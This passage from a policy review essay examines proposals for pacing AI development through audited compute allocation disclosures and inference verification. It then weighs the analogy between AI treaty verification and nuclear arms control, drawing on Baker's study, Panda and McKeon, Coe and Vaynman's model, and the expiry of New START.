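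Brundage co-wrote both reports, and Scher, who had cited Baker's draft in 2024, co-wrote the Oxford one. Ideas could therefore have passed between the two groups in either direction before publication, so similar proposals do not show who had them first.

### Pacing and the demand for audited compute

In the summer of 2026 the debate turned to "pacing", or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *How to pace the US frontier* with ideas for domestic rules that could later become international. They had recently published *AI 2040: Plan A* through the AI Futures Project, proposing an international agreement.

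According to Lui's *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026), Plan A would first verify inference, the work of running a finished model. Inspectors would confirm that chips only run permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training. Checks on training would follow. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into the first stage, because verified training, although harder, would let some development continue. Baker's 2025 report covers both kinds of verification, but the overlap is not evidence that it influenced Plan A.

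Provable inference, for which Anthropic had promised a prototype, would suit the first stage. Anthropic suggests in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that its cryptographic proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. The proofs would cover only the responses a company chose to prove, so inspectors would still need a way to find undeclared computing.

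A proposal called verified compute allocation disclosures starts from this need. AI companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between uses, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips depends on disclosures of this kind. For example, if companies had to wait before using a new model internally, an auditor who saw only some of a company's chips could not know whether the model was already running on the others. Lifland wants to limit research compute as well as training runs, because researchers could otherwise keep improving their algorithms during a pause in training and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended.

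Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every workload, with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the user and other details that depend on the kind of work.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, estimates idle time, and decides which workloads make AI more capable.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from those it has classified as not improving capabilities.
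4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Step 3 is more likely to sample projects that use more compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. A reader would still have to recognise that project as mislabelled from the company's own description.

In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on improving capabilities from 66% to 20% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI itself) by a year. They do not expect a year to be enough and want governments to use the time to adopt a more durable agreement such as Plan A.

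Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They hope to limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

Lifland divides the audit into two tasks: checking that the compute auditors can see follows the reported allocation, and checking that there is no other compute. These tasks closely match Baker's subgoals for known and hidden data centres, and the whole procedure resembles the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart took from Baker's draft. However, Lifland does not name Baker as a source when stating the two tasks, nor do Dean and Larsen when setting out their logging, classification and disclosure steps, and the similarity alone does not establish influence.

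The disclosures also cover the purpose of AI work, which Baker's layers were not designed to measure. A sensor or a network tap might show that a chip was training a model, but not whether the training was for safety research or for building a stronger system. Running a finished model is just as ambiguous, since Dean and Larsen count it as capabilities work when it produces training data. Auditors would therefore have to judge the purpose of the work as well as confirm that it took place, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition for auditors to use.

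## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over the nuclear analogy

An appendix to Baker's 2023 study lists four differences between verifying nuclear treaties and verifying AI ones. Governments agreed to nuclear inspections after seeing what the bomb could do, while some of AI's risks were still speculative. Centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and AI has no obvious equivalent. AI inspectors may have to work out what a machine did from limited access to its code, hardware or models, a task with no precedent in nuclear arms control. The fourth difference makes AI treaties easier to verify, because a few companies make the high-end chips, whereas uranium and the plants that process it are more widely spread.

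Baker leaves two other comparisons open: whether AI inspectors would have to cover more equipment than nuclear inspectors, and whether they would need to see more secret information. Baker also expects states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, since AI security was a lower priority in 2023, though this might change as the dangers become more pressing.

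Baker concedes these differences and claims only that, after the two preparations, the main obstacles to checking AI chips would be no larger than ones states have already overcome. This does not imply that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, or that rival governments would sign a treaty. A footnote lists the other reasons for failure that the study sets aside, including partisan obstruction, international tension and technology that changes faster than negotiators can work.

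Most critics address a broader comparison between AI and nuclear technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested an equivalent of the American agency that regulates nuclear plants. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that people have compared AI to more than fifty things, and that the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed.

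### A technology with many uses

The AI Frontiers essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* is aimed at the executives and researchers who want an agency modelled on the IAEA. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and differs so much from nuclear technology that policy should not start from the comparison.

Dual-use technology poses two problems for verification. An outsider may be unable to tell a permitted use from a forbidden one, and inspectors may see much that has nothing to do with the treaty. Nuclear technology has mainly the first problem. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the rest of the country's economy or its armed forces. AI chips have both problems. The same chips can train a customer-service model or a cyberweapon, and one data centre may hold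 work for banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency.

Baker limits verification to large-scale training, which excludes ordinary computers and greatly reduces the number of sites to check. But a large data centre still serves a mix of customers, so secrecy remains a problem that better verification methods would have to solve.

Gibbons raises a different objection, quoting a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche. They argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Gibbons adds that the harm from AI comes later, when individuals misuse released models on a large scale. Like the *AI Frontiers* essay, this objection concerns the general analogy.

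For Baker's study, the objection is mainly about time. The advance audit in Baker's example would, if it worked, stop a dangerous model before its release. But nuclear verifiers often had time to work slowly. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia over its banned missile, which would be far too long for a training run that lasts months. Shavit's design aims for detection within 30 days, and the nuclear record provides little evidence that states can build a system that fast.

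### Inspections within states and between them

The most direct challenge to AI writers' use of nuclear history came in September 2026, in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter article by Panda and James McKeon (Panda 2026). They say that "AI thinkers" often move freely between two kinds of verification. The first is the IAEA's work within states, checking that civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian. The second is arms control between states, in which each party checks whether the other's behaviour matches what they agreed.

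Baker does keep the two apart when describing them, and notes that the United States and Russia organised their own inspections, without the IAEA.

The study draws its lessons for AI from both kinds and treats a precedent from either as sufficient. On physical access to secrets, it cites IAEA cameras near sensitive centrifuges and American and Russian inspectors near each other's warheads. On cost, its only comparison is with the IAEA.

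No nuclear system faced all of these obstacles together. IAEA safeguards cover private companies in many countries, but they mainly bind states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers volunteered some of their commercial plants for inspection, which eased other countries' fears of a commercial disadvantage. The United States and Russia inspected missiles, bombers and warheads at each other's military sites, but under annual quotas. An AI treaty between the United States and China would need accounting as thorough as the IAEA's inside both rivals' leading companies. States that accepted each burden separately might still refuse the combination, so Panda and McKeon's complaint has some force against Baker's conclusion, though not against the history behind it.

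### Technical and political obstacles

Panda and McKeon also argue that domestic and international politics were the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification, although the available technology limited it too. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, takes nearly the opposite view, saying that nuclear non-proliferation "happened largely because of technology", since adversaries could not trust each other's promises until they had tools to check them.

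Baker's section on negotiations has evidence for both views. The first American and Soviet missile treaties relied on satellites, without which neither side could have counted the other's missiles with much confidence. But after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA concluded that its existing agreements already allowed it to take environmental samples and to demand building designs earlier, but it had not used these powers.

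The experts Baker cites give various reasons for the original gap in IAEA safeguards. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them. They also believed that few states could build a complete nuclear fuel cycle alone. Wide access for inspectors was politically unacceptable, and the agency had no good methods for finding hidden sites.

Other cases were more plainly political. Major uranium producers opposed safeguards on uranium mines. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, required both countries to share data from missile tests. The chief American negotiator wrote that verification did not need this data, but some senators had insisted on it because such data had been important under an earlier treaty.

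Baker does address politics, but writes mostly about what negotiators wanted from inspections and much less about why governments wanted a treaty in the first place. Baker relies mainly on the IAEA talks and calls the account "relatively light". Baker also tends to turn political objections into engineering tasks. For example, if companies fear for their secrets, engineers should design checks that protect them. This works when the fear is sincere, but a government that uses secrecy as an excuse will find another excuse.

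In practice, the two sides want much the same work. Panda and McKeon recommend preparing the technical tools now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. Panda had also written a background paper for a meeting on AI and nuclear risk. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in March that experts at the meeting discussed how to apply lessons from the nuclear age to AI.

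In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. National rules with outside audits could serve as the incomplete first system that Baker recommends. But Baker's precedents for gradual growth are international agreements, so they do not show that a national system would grow into a treaty.

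### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests.

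In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this episode to warn people designing limits on AI. Neither number of inspections came from a scientific calculation. If 50 earthquakes a year had looked suspicious, three inspections would have covered 6% of them and seven would have covered 14%, and no seismologist could say which was enough. Each government had to decide how much doubt it would tolerate and how much access it would give to possible spies.

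Better instruments, including the sensor network in Baker's study, later removed much of the technical difficulty. But the comprehensive test ban of 1996 had not entered into force when Baker wrote, because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it had not done so. This supports Panda and McKeon's point about politics. The 1963 treaty is also encouraging for AI, since governments were able to agree on the parts they could check from a distance.

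### Why arms control is rare

Daley's argument builds on Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Coe and Vaynman start from the premise that arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing on limits. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why states seldom agree, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. They argue that this openness is the problem, because inspectors who can see whether a state is arming can also see where its forces are weak.

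In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other might respond with its own build-up or an attack. A deal avoids these costs. Let *S* be the value that the deal saves, *λ* the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Success becomes visible to everyone, so a cheat loses the benefits of the deal with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). If the attempt costs *k* and success would bring a gain of *G*, then, leaving out a small discount for later payoffs, a deal can prevent cheating when

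[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

With invented values of *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 20, *G* = 100 and *k* = 1, the temptation on the right side is 9. If satellites and spies detect 10% of attempts, the left side is 3.8 and the deal fails. If inspectors raise the detection rate to 40%, the left side rises to 9.2 and the deal can hold.

But the inspections that raise *τ* may also make the inspected state easier to attack. If they give the inspecting state too large an advantage, it has a reason to break the deal itself. Sometimes no level of access is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe, so the two states cannot agree even though both would gain.

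Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, they argue, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

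Baker takes precedents from verification systems that states adopted, whereas Coe and Vaynman also count the attempts that produced nothing. They would expect states to reach an agreement where something as simple as New START's soft covers could protect the secrets. Baker's examples therefore show that states can sometimes verify compliance while protecting their secrets, but not how often they do.

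The theory also complicates the dispute over politics and technology. According to Coe and Vaynman, domestic politics obstructs arms control because hawks on one side demand more intrusive inspections than the other side will accept. If so, a method that reveals less would ease the political problem, which is a reason to put engineering first, as Baker does. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leadership or social unrest can make an agreement possible, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

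### More assurance, more exposure

Daley argues that in AI these problems make one another worse. The article considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. A joint body would compare records of chip use with lists of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong. Both countries could continue developing AI, but each would have warning of what the other was doing.

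Detailed records give inspectors more assurance, but they also reveal more to a rival, such as when a company is training its next model and how many chips it is using. If the company removes those details, inspectors are less sure that it isn't hiding another training run. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find violations, but also infer secrets from records that once looked harmless. Domestic opponents of the treaty can cite any remaining doubt to demand more access, which would reveal still more information.

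Daley treats AI verification in general as the problem and borrows methods from arms control without assuming that AI competition works like nuclear competition. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on equality, with each side able to destroy the other. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to give its rival any warning. Daley assumes that both countries want the agreement, much as Baker does, and neither shows that they would want it.

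Baker's main answer to the problem of secrecy is the privacy-preserving check. No finished version existed in 2023, and there is still none that could cover a whole treaty. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains that one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, with proof that it used the right program and the right data. If inspectors receive only "within the limit" or "over the limit", better analysis can reveal much less, which weakens the circle that Daley describes.

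For a treaty, such a check would have to hide the data, work on equipment that both governments trust, and resist a state that spends heavily on faking the result. It would also need to cover every relevant chip, because even a perfect proof about declared work would not reveal a hidden data centre. Finding hidden sites would still require intelligence, inspections or lists of chips, all of which expose some information.

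After an unfavourable result, inspectors would also need to know whether they had found a violation, a fault or an innocent mistake, and the obvious way to find out is to look at the information the check was designed to hide. Frequent false alarms, like those in Kimpson's test of a current sensor, would make this problem routine. A privacy-preserving check therefore needs a follow-up procedure that also protects secrets, such as an investigation in a closed facility that both sides control.

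Verifying an AI treaty would leave some doubt, as nuclear verification always has. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether undeclared activity existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, yet governments kept the system. Its record on confidentiality is also encouraging. According to an IAEA history from 1998, which Baker quotes, no state had complained of a leak of safeguards information since 1970, although the agency was judging itself.

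### After New START

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to extending it: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American concern that the US arsenal might be too small as China's grew. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, records that Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after the invasion. Neither account attributes these events to a failure to detect cheating.

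Other nuclear agreements have failed in different ways, and only some of the failures count against verification.

| Case | What verifiers found | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | The IAEA missed the secret programme | War exposed it, and governments strengthened safeguards |
| North Korea | Early inspections showed that it had processed more plutonium than it declared | Diplomacy failed, and it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons |
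| INF Treaty | The United States detected a banned Russian missile | The United States withdrew |
| New START | Washington mostly confirmed Russian compliance | Russia suspended transparency, and the treaty later expired |

Detection failed in Iraq. In North Korea and under the INF Treaty, one side found evidence of a violation but could not restore compliance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, argued in August that Washington is often reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Even excellent sensors would not save an agreement then. The INF Treaty is a counterexample because Washington did act, but the treaty ended as a result.

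In July the same organisation had applied a harsher version of this argument to AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) said that China wants AI arms control because it is behind in important areas and intends to cheat while the United States obeys the rules. It compared this with German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet behaviour in the Cold War. The record Baker describes gives the Soviet comparison only limited support. Washington made several accusations under the early treaties, which had weak verification, but only one serious accusation of secret cheating under the three treaties with extensive inspections. Expecting cheating is also a reason to want strong verification, provided someone will act on the findings.

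The loss of New START does more damage to Baker's second preparation, which relies on inspections growing stronger over time, because they have recently grown weaker. Perry World House also reports that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, and doubts that anyone can rebuild the old treaties now that there are three major nuclear powers. Another of its papers, *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that rivals must be open to a deal before the means of enforcing it matter, and that they do not seem to be today.

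Political will may come sooner for AI than for nuclear weapons. Perry World House says concern about AI has already produced modest international cooperation on nuclear risks, outside the usual arms control talks. But an AI inspection system would depend on continuing consent, as New START's did, and withdrawing that consent could have consequences sooner. In Shavit's example, a violator needs only a month for a forbidden training run, so a country that suspended AI inspections could finish one before its rivals had agreed on a response.
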